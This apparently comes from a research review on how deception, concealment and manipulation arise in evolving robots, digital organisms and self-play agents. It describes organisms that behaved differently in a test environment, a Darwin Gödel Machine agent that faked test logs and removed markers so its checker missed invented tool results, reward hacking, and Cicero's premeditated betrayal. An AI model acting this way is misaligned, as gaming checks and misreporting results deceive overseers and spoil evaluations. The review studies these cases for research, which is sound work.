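A signal can still be partly honest when a successful faker gains more than he loses by faking. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* describes a mating game in which a female gains 1 by accepting a high-quality male and loses 1 by accepting a low-quality one, compared with refusing. She should therefore accept signallers as long as fewer than half are fakes. Suppose that a quarter of males are high-quality and always signal, that any male gains 1 from being accepted, and that faking the signal lowers a low-quality male's payoff by 0.4.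 In the mixed equilibrium, a third of low-quality males fake the signal, so half of all signals are false, and females accept 40 per cent of signallers.

If the penalty for faking doubles to 0.8, half of the signals are still false, but females now accept 80 per cent of signallers. This is because the females' payoffs determine the share of false signals, while the penalty determines how often females believe a signal. A moderate penalty therefore makes the signal more useful to honest males without making lies rarer, and lying stops only when the penalty exceeds the gain. People may respond to penalties more directly. *Receivers Limit the Prevalence of Deception in Humans* (David, Condon and colleagues, 2011) found that footballers faked fouls less when they risked a larger loss by doing it.

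Simulations don't always produce a stable mixture of honesty and lying. *When honesty and cheating pay off* (Számadó, 2017) reports that some earlier simulations of bluffing in animal contests found many mixtures of strategies, including bluffing, while others found none.

### Why silence may outlast lies

The plant model of Scott and colleagues includes both listeners that evolve and the kind of local competition that produces spite. When insects attack a plant, other plants connected to it by underground fungi often strengthen their defences. These neighbours also compete with the attacked plant, because only a fixed number of offspring can grow up on the patch they share.

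In the model, a plant could gain by sending a false alarm, because its rivals would waste resources on defence. But selection then favoured plants that ignored alarms, so lying did not last. Honest warnings did not last either, because they helped competitors. Hiding the signs of an attack could last, as long as hiding them harmed the plant less than a warned neighbour would benefit from defending itself. Receivers can evolve to ignore false signals, but this does not recover information that a rival has hidden.

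The fungus had different incentives because it trades nutrients for the plants' carbon, so it benefits when all its partners are healthy. Selection favoured fungi that detected attacks and warned the other plants, but never fungi that sent false alarms. Plants benefited from responding to the fungus and ignoring each other, even though the plants and the fungus could all signal through the same network.

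### Agents that learn to communicate

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) tested cheap talk between neural networks trained by policy gradient. Two agents had to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each had private values for the items. They took turns making proposals, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest one. In some versions the agents saw each other's proposals, which were binding, while in others they saw only strings of symbols that had no meaning at the start of training.

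Selfish agents learned to compromise when they could see the proposals, but they never learned to use the symbols. With only symbols, selfish pairs earned 75 per cent of the highest possible joint reward, about the same as the 77 per cent they earned with no communication. Agents that shared their rewards earned 99 per cent with symbols and 95 per cent without. A classifier trained to predict the second agent's private values from the messages was right 81 per cent of the time for agents that shared rewards and 25 per cent for selfish agents, compared with 20 per cent without the messages.

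The selfish agents mostly repeated a single symbol, as the theory of babbling suggests. They couldn't have learned to lie, because a message has to mean something to the listener before it can mislead. Language models, by contrast, begin with a language that their listeners already understand, and the listeners often believe what they say.

Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, varied the conflict of interest more finely. The sender and receiver each had a target point on a circle where they wanted the receiver's choice to land, and the angle between the two targets measured how far their interests diverged. An uninformed guess misses both targets by 90 degrees on average, so the sender prefers full honesty to silence only if the angle is less than 90 degrees. Standard learning algorithms produced communication when interests partly conflicted,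 but the amount of information fell as the angle grew and was negligible from 120 degrees. They also separated communication, which benefits both agents, from manipulation, which benefits only the sender. Counting how often messages change the receiver's behaviour does not distinguish between them. In Cao's negotiation game, they found that communication emerged only if both agents could benefit from it.

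*On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (2020) is consistent with this, even though its agents developed a shared language faster when they competed. The competition was between teams of two, and the agents talked to their own teammates, whose interests matched theirs. Noukhovitch and colleagues dispute that the teams were really competing.

### Selecting groups instead of individuals

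Another way to align interests is to change which agents selection compares. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) did this with population-based training in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. Their 50 agents played two games in groups of five. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the players pick too many. Evolution adjusted the usual training settings and a small "reward network", which could make an agent value or dislike other players' rewards.

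| What evolution worked on | How agents were grouped | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No reward network | At random | No apples in Cleanup, and about 400 in Harvest from picking as fast as possible |
| A reward network for each agent, selected by that agent's own score | At random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| A reward network for each agent, selected by that agent's own score | Cooperative agents with each other | High scores in both games |
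| One reward network for all five players, selected by the group's total score | At random | High scores in both games |

Agents that evolved their social motives individually mostly stayed selfish. Selecting the motives by the group's total score produced cooperation, although individual scores still decided which behaviour networks the program copied. This version also gave all five players the same motives, so the experiment can't show how much of the cooperation was due to the group score alone.

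Wang and colleagues' study also measured cooperation rather than honesty. Every agent could see the others' rewards accurately, and the program that grouped cooperative agents together used accurate information about how each had behaved. They suggest adding noise or deception to these signals in later work. An agent selected for its group's success would have less reason to mislead other members, but could still gain by misleading outsiders.

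Small groups help sustain cooperation when they compete with other groups, but they encourage spite when their members compete only with each other. In simulated selection among language-model strategies, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) found that cooperation partly survived in groups of four in two of three games, but collapsed in groups of 64. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) found that selection within a single small group favoured the model that contributed least.

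### Repeated meetings and reputation

Cao and colleagues suspected that their selfish agents failed to communicate partly because they had no memory of earlier games, so a partner could not punish a broken promise. Suppose a lie earns the sender 4 points more than honesty would, each later honest exchange earns it 1 point, and a partner who discovers the lie never listens again. The sender then benefits from lying only if it expects fewer than four further exchanges with that partner. The same calculation applies to evolved and gradient-trained agents, provided that their training score includes the later exchanges.

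Partner choice has a similar effect. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) analyses gradient learners that can drop one partner and find another. This works as a weak form of ostracism, because cooperators can stay together, while a defector can exploit each new partner only once.

Reputation can warn partners about a liar they haven't yet met, but learning agents find it hard to build a reputation system from scratch. They have to learn both to judge others and to respond to those judgements, and neither skill is useful without the other. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes earlier experiments as strong evidence that agents fail at this without built-in help. It also criticises a 2025 method that multiplied agents' rewards by their own reputations, because this assumed that a good reputation is worth having, which the method was meant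 to show. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) instead trains both skills on the game's own rewards, but warns that training them together can become unstable.

Many systems also give every agent the same accurate record of everyone's conduct. *Gossip Agents* (2026) instead has agents pass reputations to one another. This is more realistic, but gossip is itself cheap talk, and an agent that gains from a rival's bad reputation has a reason to invent one.

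Reputation can also reward pretence. As *The Confidence Game* notes, economists have known since 1982 that when people are unsure whether someone is trustworthy, an untrustworthy person can gain by behaving well for a while. Being able to recognise individuals can also help selfish agents. In another of Cao's experiments, a selfish agent negotiated with ten partners, only one of which cared about the joint reward. When the selfish agent could tell its partners apart, its score against the generous one rose from 81 to 96 per cent of the maximum. Even when the same agents meet repeatedly, lying doesn't always decline. *When Agents Lie* (2026) found that over ten rounds, lying fell for some language models in some games but persisted or increased in others.

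### Better listeners and better lies

Adapting listeners may also select for lies that are harder to detect. *Efficacy in deceptive vocal exaggeration of human body size* describes an arms race in animal communication, in which receivers learn to ignore or discount exaggerated signals and signallers evolve to overcome these defences. Designers of self-play leagues deliberately create a similar process by training exploiters to find weaknesses that the main agents then learn to fix.

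Detection can even let listeners tolerate more lying. The listener in the earlier example should stop following signals once 75 per cent of them are false. If it learns to spot and ignore 80 per cent of lies, it can benefit from following the remaining signals until about 94 per cent of all signals are false. Most of those lies fail, but selection favors the kinds that succeed. If the listener doesn't get better at detecting lies, the undetectable ones spread until it no longer benefits from following signals.

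Whether listeners keep up depends partly on how fast each side adapts, but the two models seem to disagree about whether faster adaptation helps. Calvano and colleagues obtained informative messages when the receiver adapted faster than the sender, and conjecture that a slower receiver would do worse. Vieira and Fontanari found that in finite populations the side that evolved more slowly was more likely to win. In their simulations, agents copied more successful members of their own side, and no mutation reintroduced a strategy that had died out. If most senders happened to be honest for a while, fast-evolving receivers could all become believers. Liars could then take over permanently, because receivers had no disbelievers left to copy.

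Calvano and colleagues' perfectly responsive receiver can't get stuck this way. Fast adaptation therefore helps listeners only if they can still change their responses. An evolving population can keep that ability by continuing to mutate or by keeping older agents in the pool. Gradient self-play can also train listeners alongside speakers.

Whether lying is worthwhile also depends on how often claims are checked. If a lie gains g when it succeeds and loses k when a check exposes it, lying loses more than it gains on average once the chance of exposure exceeds g/(g + k). With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, checking one claim in five reduces the average gain from lying to zero. This works only if checks find the truth regardless of how convincing the claim is. In *The Confidence Game*, users learn how well an agent performs only when they delegate a task to it, so a user who stops trusting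 an agent also stops finding out whether it has become honest.

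## What evolved robots and digital organisms did

Models can show which signals would survive under given payoffs, but finding out what evolving agents do requires experiments. The most informative experiments use the foraging robots described earlier, because the experimenters changed which robots lived together and which competed but kept the arena, controllers and mutation method the same.

### Four ways to choose the parents

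Floreano and colleagues placed ten robots at random in a simulated arena three metres square, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Every 50 milliseconds, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost a point if it was at the poison. Each colony had ten one-minute trials, so a robot could earn at most 12,000 points. The first controllers had random connections and couldn't steer towards the food. After 500 generations, the researchers loaded evolved controllers into real robots, which behaved as the simulated robots had.

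The population consisted of 100 colonies of ten robots each. In two of the four treatments the robots in a colony were clones, and in the other two they were unrelated. For each kind of colony, the parents were either the 200 highest-scoring robots in the population or all the robots in the 20 highest-scoring colonies. The researchers ran each treatment 20 times from new random controllers, and another 20 times with the blue lights disabled. *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (Mitri, 2009), a doctoral thesis by one of the experimenters, gives the effect of the lights on the average score.

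| Colony-mates | What the program ranked | How the robots used the light | Score compared with colonies without lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colonies | To mark the food (12 runs) or the poison (8 runs) | +14.1% |
| Clones | Individual robots | To mark the food or the poison | +16.7% |
| Unrelated | Colonies | To mark the food or the poison | +7.1% |
| Unrelated | Individual robots | Mostly away from the food, though others still approached the light in 17 of 20 runs | −4.7% |

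A light away from the food can be a warning. In seven of the eight runs where colony-selected clones marked the poison, the other robots avoided blue light. Robots earned 33 per cent of the maximum score when they marked the poison, compared with 43 per cent when they marked the food. The same light misleads robots that approach it, as unrelated robots selected individually usually did.

Misleading signals evolved in only one of the four treatments, although all four ranked their candidates and used mutation and recombination. Neither a relative score nor an evolutionary update was therefore enough to produce them. The treatments differed in whether a robot's genes benefited when a colony-mate ate. When colony-mates were clones, one that found food passed on the same controller as the robot that signalled. Under colony selection, a colony-mate's meal raised the score that decided whether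 the signaller reproduced. Misleading signals evolved in the fourth treatment, which had neither clones nor colony selection, so a colony-mate's meal did not benefit the signaller's genes.

Individual selection also made honest signals less frequent. Among clones that marked the poison, robots at the poison lit up 82.3 per cent of the time when the program ranked colonies, but only 18.3 per cent of the time when it ranked individuals.

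### Room at the food or a better rank

Spite probably played little part in these signals, because each robot met so few of its competitors. A robot that ruined the scores of all nine colony-mates would rise at most nine ranks out of 1,000. Less crowding could bring a much larger gain. If all ten robots stayed at the food and shared its eight spaces evenly, each would feed 80 per cent of the time. If two left, the other eight could feed all the time and score 25 per cent more. Floreano and colleagues also explain the signals as a way to reduce competition near the food.

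That gain does not depend on ranking, so a gradient learner maximising its absolute payoff should also benefit from sending others away. This is an inference from the experiment's design, which included no unranked treatment and no gradient-trained robots. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the task with gradient learners.

The closest gradient-trained experiment is in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020). Simulated agents moved around a grid, either covering ground or finding paths to their goals, and exchanged messages through a neural network. Blumenkamp and Prorok first used policy gradients to train the whole team to maximise its total reward. They then replaced one member with an agent that maximised only its own reward, and kept the others' parameters fixed. When the agents drew their rewards from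 a limited pool, the self-interested agent learned messages that manipulated the others, and it earned significantly more than the cooperative team.

This agent learned to mislead others without a population, mutation or any reward for beating them. But it had two advantages over the robots. Its listeners had learned to rely on teammates' messages and could no longer adapt, while the robots' listeners kept evolving. The gradient also passed through the listeners' networks, so the training algorithm could calculate how changing a message would alter each listener's choice of action. The robots' controllers, by contrast, had to improve by trial and error. The experiment supports the inference that absolute payoff is enough for deception to emerge, but it can't show how often gradient-trained robots would send false signals in Floreano's arena.

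Selfish agents trained with gradient methods often make little use of a communication code they have to develop from scratch. This happened in the negotiation games described earlier, and *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* mentions a 2019 study that found the same in social dilemmas, where each agent's interest conflicts with the group's.

### Hiding the food without going dark

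Mitri and colleagues followed the fourth treatment generation by generation to find out why robots kept approaching a light that seemed to lead them astray. They measured how well the light revealed the food's location. At each moment before a robot reached the food, they ranked the four quarters of its field of view from brightest to darkest in blue and noted which one contained the food. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of time that the food was in each, the information in the light is

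I = 1 − H / ln 4, where H = −Σ p ln p

This is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter and 1 if its rank is always the same.

In the first few generations, robots lit up about half the time wherever they were. As more of them gathered at the food, the information in their light about its location rose to a peak of 0.12 in generation 16. Information would have that value if, for example, the food was in the brightest quarter 52 per cent of the time and equally likely to be in each of the other three. Robots that approached blue light found food faster, so attraction to it spread.

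The light then brought competitors to the food, and the information it provided fell sharply between generations 16 and 46. Robots lit up less often overall, with the steepest drop at the food, and after generation 52 they were less likely to light up there than at the poison. Their tendency to signal away from the food therefore came mainly from switching off at the food. This makes sense because staying dark while feeding protects a robot's place immediately, while lighting up elsewhere helps it only later, if it reaches the food while the others are still away.

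The light never became completely uninformative, partly because robots still crowded together at the food. Eight robots that each light up 12 per cent of the time give off almost as much light as one robot that is always lit. Selection against lighting up at the food also weakened as the light became less informative, because other robots were less attracted to it, so lighting up drew fewer competitors and reduced a robot's score less. Mitri and colleagues found the expected link between the robots' attraction to light and the strength of this selection, but it was weak. The correlation averaged 0.13 and was statistically significant in 11 of the 20 runs.

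The researchers also tested whether new mutations maintained the signal. From generation 250 onwards, they cut the rates of mutation and recombination a hundredfold. Lighting at the food fell from 12 to 8 per cent of the time, but the information in the signal did not fall. With fewer harmful mutations, the robots had become better at finding food, and the larger crowd there made up for the less frequent lighting.

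Individual robots differed widely from the averages. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent never lit up at the food, while 11.2 per cent did so more than half the time. Robots also varied in how they responded to blue light, and about a third avoided it. A developer who picked one robot from this training run could therefore get one that never signalled at the food or one that usually did.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of stories from researchers who work with artificial evolution, reports that some competing robots hid food with their bodies. They still lit up after finding it but drove behind it, where others could not see the light. An experimenter who only counted flashes would have recorded these robots as honest signallers.

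### Relatives and reliable signals

The 2007 experiment tested only clones and unrelated robots. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, added three levels of relatedness in between. They used colonies of eight robots, only six of which could fit at the food, and always selected robots individually. Relatedness, r, was the chance that a robot receiving a signal was a clone of the sender. They set r to 0, 0.25, 0.54, 0.75 or 1 by mixing clones in different proportions, and ran each level 30 times.

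Theory predicts a gradual change. In the simplest version, by W. D. Hamilton, a robot's genes benefit from sharing a location if rb is greater than c, where r is relatedness, b is the total gain to its colony-mates and c is its own loss. If the sender loses 1 point by signalling honestly and the others gain 3 in total, selection should favour honest signalling once relatedness exceeds one third.

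The light became more reliable as relatedness rose, with a correlation of 0.58. Scores also rose with relatedness, up to a relatedness of 0.75. To check whether the signals caused the rise in scores, the researchers also evolved robots that could not see blue light. These robots' scores had no significant relationship with relatedness. The results were similar when robots lost 0.04 points for each moment they lit up.

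How often robots lit up was a poor measure of honesty. When lighting up carried no penalty, closely related robots did not do it significantly more than unrelated ones. Across populations, the correlation between signalling frequency and score was 0.88 for clones and −0.49 for unrelated robots. A study that measured deception by counting messages could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whether the listeners were related to the signallers.

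Robots can also evolve not to signal for reasons unrelated to deception. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, used a genetic algorithm to evolve pairs of robots that shared a controller and a score, so neither could gain by misleading the other. When the robots had a compass that pointed to the food, they stopped using their signal completely. Without the compass, chance determined whether they communicated. Three runs with the same algorithm and task earned similar scores, but the robots signalled the food in one run, used a permanent beacon in another, and did not use the signal in the third.

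### Were the foraging robots deceived?

The 2007 paper called the unrelated robots' signals "deceptive". Mitri reused the material in the 2009 thesis but left that word out of the description of the result, and the next chapter explained the result as robots suppressing information. The change matters because researchers often cite these robots as proof that evolution produces deception.

The robots' scores partly support the milder description. Robots slightly attracted to blue light had the highest average score, 0.29 of the maximum, but scores did not differ significantly among robots that were mildly attracted to the light, indifferent to it or mildly averse to it. Only the 2.3 per cent of robots with more extreme responses did very badly, averaging 0.01. Most robots therefore lost little by responding to the light as they did.

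Mitri attributes the colonies' overall loss to this small group, but the group can account for only part of it. Colonies with lights scored 4.7 per cent below colonies without them, while raising the group's average from 0.01 to 0.29 would add about 0.006 to the population's average, or roughly 2 per cent.

The 2010 experiment provides stronger evidence that the lights did harm. Unrelated robots that could see blue light scored significantly lower than unrelated robots that could not. The thesis defines a deceptive signal as one that leaves receivers worse off than if they had not perceived it, and on average these signals meet that definition. However, a mutation that makes a robot chase or flee blue light can ruin its score only if the robot can see the light, so some of the loss may have come from faulty responses that no sender had exploited.

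The evidence better supports the view that most of these robots evolved to conceal information than that they evolved to mislead. Some may also have misled others by lighting up away from the food, but the experiments do not show how much of that behaviour evolved because it misled others. Nobody has reported a test that would separate concealing from misleading, such as disabling the robots' lights only when they are away from the food and checking whether they eat less.

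### Organisms that stopped when tested

An evolving system can also hide something from its experimenter. In a story that Lehman and colleagues collected, Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for space in a computer, adapt to high mutation rates. He tried to keep them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

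Copying speeds stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. The organisms had evolved not to copy themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in the main environment.

Ofria next gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main one, so the organisms could no longer tell the two apart. They evolved to randomize whether they performed the tasks that sped up their copying. If an organism performs such a task with probability p, its chance of skipping the task during the test and performing it later is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each family line and deleting any organism that was about to copy itself faster than its ancestors.

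The first trick is close to deception, because the organisms survived by behaving differently during the test, which gave a false result. They didn't need to understand the test, because a mutation that tied copying to a particular input was enough. The system kept that mutation because its measurements were wrong. The second trick relied on luck and did not involve recognising the test. In both cases the organisms competed with one another, but they gained by getting past the test, not by misleading a competitor. A gradient learner that faced the same predictable test would also get more reward by slowing down only when it saw the test inputs.

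Many of the collection's other stories are about reward hacking. One system evolved repairs to faulty programs and scored them by comparing their output with target files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring software then gave it and all its competitors perfect marks. The trick can't have spread through spite, because it helped the competitors just as much. In a student tournament of five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board, an evolved player learned to make its first move extremely far away. Opposing programs enlarged their boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. The player exploited its opponents, but they had received accurate information about the move.

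### The Darwin Gödel Machine's faked results

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-modifying coding system that Boudry and Müller's group disagreed about, uses a different kind of mutation. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the language models' parameters stay fixed and only the agents' programs evolve. The system selects parents mostly by their test scores, but also favors those with few offspring.

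Reports about the system often combine two incidents. In the first, an agent wrote a log showing that six software tests had passed when it had not run any of them. Sakana AI's account of the project, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, adds that the agent later took such logs as evidence that its changes worked. Zhang and colleagues observed the same habit in the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when its input became very long. Gradient training had produced that model before the evolutionary search began, so evolution did not create the habit.

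The second incident came when the researchers tried to remove the habit. They inserted special markers in an agent's log whenever it really used a tool, and a checking program searched the model's ordinary text for those markers. A marker there would show that the model was imitating a tool. Agents could score up to 2 by avoiding such imitation and using tools in every call to the model. The researchers hid the checking program from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

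In a run of 150 modifications, one agent scored 1.67, partly by filtering out invented tool results. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, but the second modification had removed the markers, so the checker could no longer detect the tool results that the model still invented. The researchers found the change by reading the agent's archived code. They also noticed that this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see the checking program.

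The published change replaced the markers with a tidier way of recording the same information, so it may have been a careless rewrite or an attempt to defeat the check. Either way, the higher score made the agent more likely to become a parent, and anyone who relied on the score would have believed the problem was solved. Selection can therefore reward a misleading change regardless of why the model made it.

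We can learn little from this case about how evolution compares with gradient training, because the system used both. A gradient-trained model proposed the change, and an evolutionary procedure rewarded it. The agents also worked on their tasks separately, so they could not mislead one another. Measuring what selection contributed would require comparing how often the model proposed removing the markers with how often such changes survived in the archive. The paper describes one such agent in detail, and Sakana AI refers to "some cases" without giving a number.

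### Why the stories give no rate

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers on digital evolution mailing lists for stories. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. The collection is good evidence that these things can happen, especially because the people who ran the experiments supplied the accounts. Like the published cases in *AI Deception*, it can't show how often they happen.

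Counting stories can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose researchers run evolutionary searches 10,000 times and find 20 deceivers, a rate of 0.2 per cent, and run gradient training 500 times and find five, a rate of 1 per cent. A complete collection of stories would contain four times as many evolved deceivers, even though gradient training produced them at five times the rate. The real collection allows an even less fair comparison, because the organisers wrote only to people who work with evolution.

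Before a story was published, a researcher also had to notice something odd, find the cause, remember it and think it worth sending in, and the organisers then had to choose it. Most of these steps favour spectacular behaviour, but the first also excludes deception that nobody notices. Ofria investigated because copying speeds rose when they should have stayed level. Researchers would probably have missed an organism that misled the test without changing any graph. The published stories could therefore overstate how often evolved agents behave strangely and leave out the most successful deceptions.

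Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers to find out how often digital evolution surprises them. A survey would give a rough idea of how common these stories are, but surprise depends on what the researcher expected. Someone who has read about Ofria's organisms may not be surprised when another population stops copying itself during a test.

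## What self-play, leagues and population-based training produced

The evolved robots had small controllers and simple tasks. Self-play and leagues have produced much stronger agents for war games, poker and negotiation, where hiding a plan or faking a threat often helps a player win. Nearly all of these agents learned by gradient or regret-minimization methods, even when they trained in a population, so they are better evidence of how varied opponents affect agents than of how mutation and selection do.

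### How AlphaStar's league chose opponents

In StarCraft II, players build armies and see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. Vinyals and colleagues first trained AlphaStar's networks to imitate human players, using 971,000 recorded games. They then improved each of the league's twelve agents with policy gradients, penalizing the agents for straying far from human play.

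The three kinds of agent differed mainly in their opponents. A main agent played about 35 per cent of its games against the current main agents, including itself, and 50 per cent against saved players from the league's whole history. The other 15 per cent were against past main exploiters and old main agents it could no longer beat.

When a main agent drew an opponent from the league's history, the program favoured opponents that often beat it. If the agent beats a given opponent with probability x, the chance of drawing that opponent is proportional to

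(1 − x)^p

where a higher p concentrates play on the hardest opponents. Suppose p is 2 and the agent beats three opponents 90, 50 and 10 per cent of the time. It would then meet them in about 1, 23 and 76 per cent of these games. A rare trick that beats the agent therefore comes up again and again until the agent learns to counter it. If the program drew evenly from hundreds of saved players, the agent could ignore the trick and still win nearly all its games.

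A main exploiter trained against the current main agents. If it had less than a 20 per cent chance of winning, it played some of its games against their older versions, preferably ones near its own level. Once it beat all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or reached a time limit, the program saved a frozen copy and reset the exploiter to the network trained to imitate humans. League exploiters searched for strategies that beat every player in the league. The program reset a league exploiter with 25 per cent probability each time it saved a copy, and never reset the main agents.

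A reset exploiter returns to human imitation and inherits nothing from its more successful neighbours, so the league had no evolutionary selection.

Vinyals and colleagues tested what the exploiters contributed by training smaller leagues on one map with one of the game's three races. They rated the main agents against a fixed set of test agents on the Elo scale, where a higher number means more wins. Main agents trained without exploiters reached 1540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824.

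A second measure, relative population performance, estimates how a league would fare against a rival league if each played its best mixture of agents. It rose from 6 per cent without exploiters to 35 per cent with main exploiters and 62 per cent with both main and league exploiters. The Elo ratings may have favoured the full league somewhat, because the test agents included 20 league exploiters from a full league run. Even so, both measures improved as each kind of exploiter was added.

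### Who reported AlphaStar's feints

The AlphaStar paper reports ratings, win rates and the units each agent built, but it does not mention feints. The usual source for the claim that AlphaStar feinted is *AI Deception*, a 2023 survey by Park and colleagues, which cites an article by the journalist Kelsey Piper. The Peking University survey discussed earlier, which has the same title, and a textbook-style overview, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), repeat the claim without adding data, so the three surveys count as one report.

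Piper's article appeared in January 2019, after a preliminary version of AlphaStar won exhibition matches against two professionals. That version could see more of the map at once and act more freely than the agents that later reached Grandmaster level. Park and colleagues credit the feints with helping AlphaStar outrank 99.8 per cent of active players, but the later agents achieved that ranking, and no one has published a count of games won by feinting.

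Human players feint too, and AlphaStar learned from their games before league training began. The network trained only to imitate people outranked 84 per cent of human players. A feint by a league agent could therefore be a human habit that league training preserved or strengthened, or something the agent discovered. Vinyals and colleagues published replays of the online games, including 90 by the imitation network and 90 by the final agents. Counting feints in both sets would show whether league training made them more common, but would not separate the league's effect from that of reinforcement learning in general.

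### Capture the flag and the outer selection step

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained a population of thirty agents to play capture the flag in teams of two, and copied the winners during training. A team scores by taking the opposing team's flag back to its own base, and players can tag opponents to send them back to their own base. For each match, the program drew teammates and opponents of similar skill from the population.

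The training had two levels. In the inner level, policy gradients trained each agent to maximize its own internal reward, which gave a weight to each of 13 events, such as picking up a flag or being tagged. In the outer level, PBT compared agents by their estimated chance of winning, and copied and altered their reward weights as well as their training settings.

A self-play agent rewarded only for match results learned nothing, so the agents needed some reward besides winning. To separate the contributions of the other components, the researchers tested pairs of agents on a version of the game with no opponents.

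| Training | Flags per match without opponents |
|---|---|
| Self-play, with the game's standard points as rewards | 9 |
| PBT, with the same standard points | 14 |
| PBT that also evolved the reward weights | 23 |
| The same, with a network that works on two timescales | 37 |

Outer selection contributed most clearly to the rise from 14 to 23, when PBT began to adjust what each agent was rewarded for. The earlier rise from 9 to 14 cannot be attributed to outer selection alone, because moving from self-play to PBT also gave the agents more varied partners and opponents. The last improvement came from the network's design.

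This test can't reveal deception, since there was no one to deceive. For full matches, Jaderberg and colleagues used a program to sort two-second stretches of play into 32 kinds of behaviour. They describe agents following teammates, defending their own base, and waiting in the opponents' base for a flag to reappear. Waiting for the flag is an ambush, but it works whether or not the opponents know about it. The researchers did not count feints, and the agents had no channel for messages.

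Capture the flag is still the large system closest to what the evolutionary argument describes, because agents that met in matches also competed to be copied. But selection did little to favor agents that misled their teammates, even though teammates were also competitors in the population, because a team wins or loses together. Misleading opponents would have raised the chance of winning, but the inner rewards already encouraged winning indirectly, so selection would not be the obvious explanation for any feints that appeared.

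### Bluffing without evolutionary selection

Poker, Stratego and Diplomacy all reward players for influencing what others believe, and the best-known programs for these games were trained without copying winning agents or mutating losing ones.

Pluribus, from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, learned no-limit poker by playing against copies of itself with a form of counterfactual regret minimisation, and used search during play. Park and colleagues describe a videoed hand against five professionals in which it made a large bet without the best cards and the others folded. Game theory predicts such bluffs, as Kuhn's three-card game showed. This one hand shows that Pluribus bluffed, but not how often or whether it bluffed more than the professionals did.

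In Stratego, each player can see where the opponent's pieces are but not their ranks. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, a program that learned by self-play using the replicator-style gradient update of Hennes and colleagues. In one game, DeepNash used a Scout, a weak piece of rank 2, to chase an opponent's 8 as if the Scout were a 10. The opponent moved its Spy, which can capture a 10, next to the Scout, and the Scout captured the Spy.

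In another game, DeepNash made a strong piece look weak by moving an unrevealed 10 as if it were a lower piece, and the opponent attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8. In a third, it brought a hidden Scout close to the opponent's 10, as a player might do with a Spy. These are clearer cases than AlphaStar's feints because a reader can see the position, the piece's true rank and the opponent's mistake. They are selected examples, though, and the paper doesn't report how often DeepNash bluffs this way.

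Diplomacy adds conversation between its seven players, who negotiate alliances and then submit their moves at the same time, so any promise can be broken. Meta's Cicero combined a language model trained on messages from human games with a planner that learned partly by self-play. *The AI Risk Spectrum* recounts how Cicero promised to support England while secretly arranging an attack with Germany. Cicero was already coordinating with Germany when it made the promise, so this was more than a later change of plan.

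Cicero learned its language from people who play a game full of betrayal, so its lies are poor evidence about the effects of self-play alone. They show that a language model and a planner can together produce premeditated deception without an evolving population. Again, the published examples don't show how often this happens.

### Exploiting a frozen opponent

Some of the most effective attacks on game-playing agents needed neither a population nor hidden information. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) attacked simulated wrestlers and runners trained by self-play. They froze one player, the victim, and trained an opponent against it with proximal policy optimisation, using less than 3 per cent as many steps as the victim's training. In a game where a runner must get past a blocker, an ordinary blocker won 47 per cent of the time, while a blocker trained to attack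 the runner won 86 per cent of the time without ever standing up.

The attacker mostly lay on the ground in odd positions, and the runner fell over. The attack stopped working when the researchers hid the attacker's position from the runner, so it depended on what the runner observed, not on physical obstruction. This is a borderline case of deception as defined earlier. The attacker's posture led the runner to act wrongly, and training reinforced it for that reason, but the attacker did not misrepresent anything in the ordinary sense. Further training against this attacker protected the runner from it, but a newly trained attacker could beat the retrained runner.

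*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to KataGo, a Go program that learned by self-play and is stronger than any human professional. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateurs could beat the attacker. Its main strategy was to let KataGo form a ring of stones and then surround the ring, a danger KataGo did not detect until it was too late. Both players can see the whole board in Go, so the attacker hid nothing and won by exploiting a mistake in how KataGo evaluated the position. Strong human players learned to do the same without a computer's help.

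*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. One trained KataGo on hand-made positions from the attack, another alternated between training attackers and training the defender, and the third replaced the network's architecture. Some of these stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three. One new attacker won 91 per cent of its games against the version trained on hand-made positions.

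A single gradient learner can therefore become an excellent exploiter if its opponent can't adapt.

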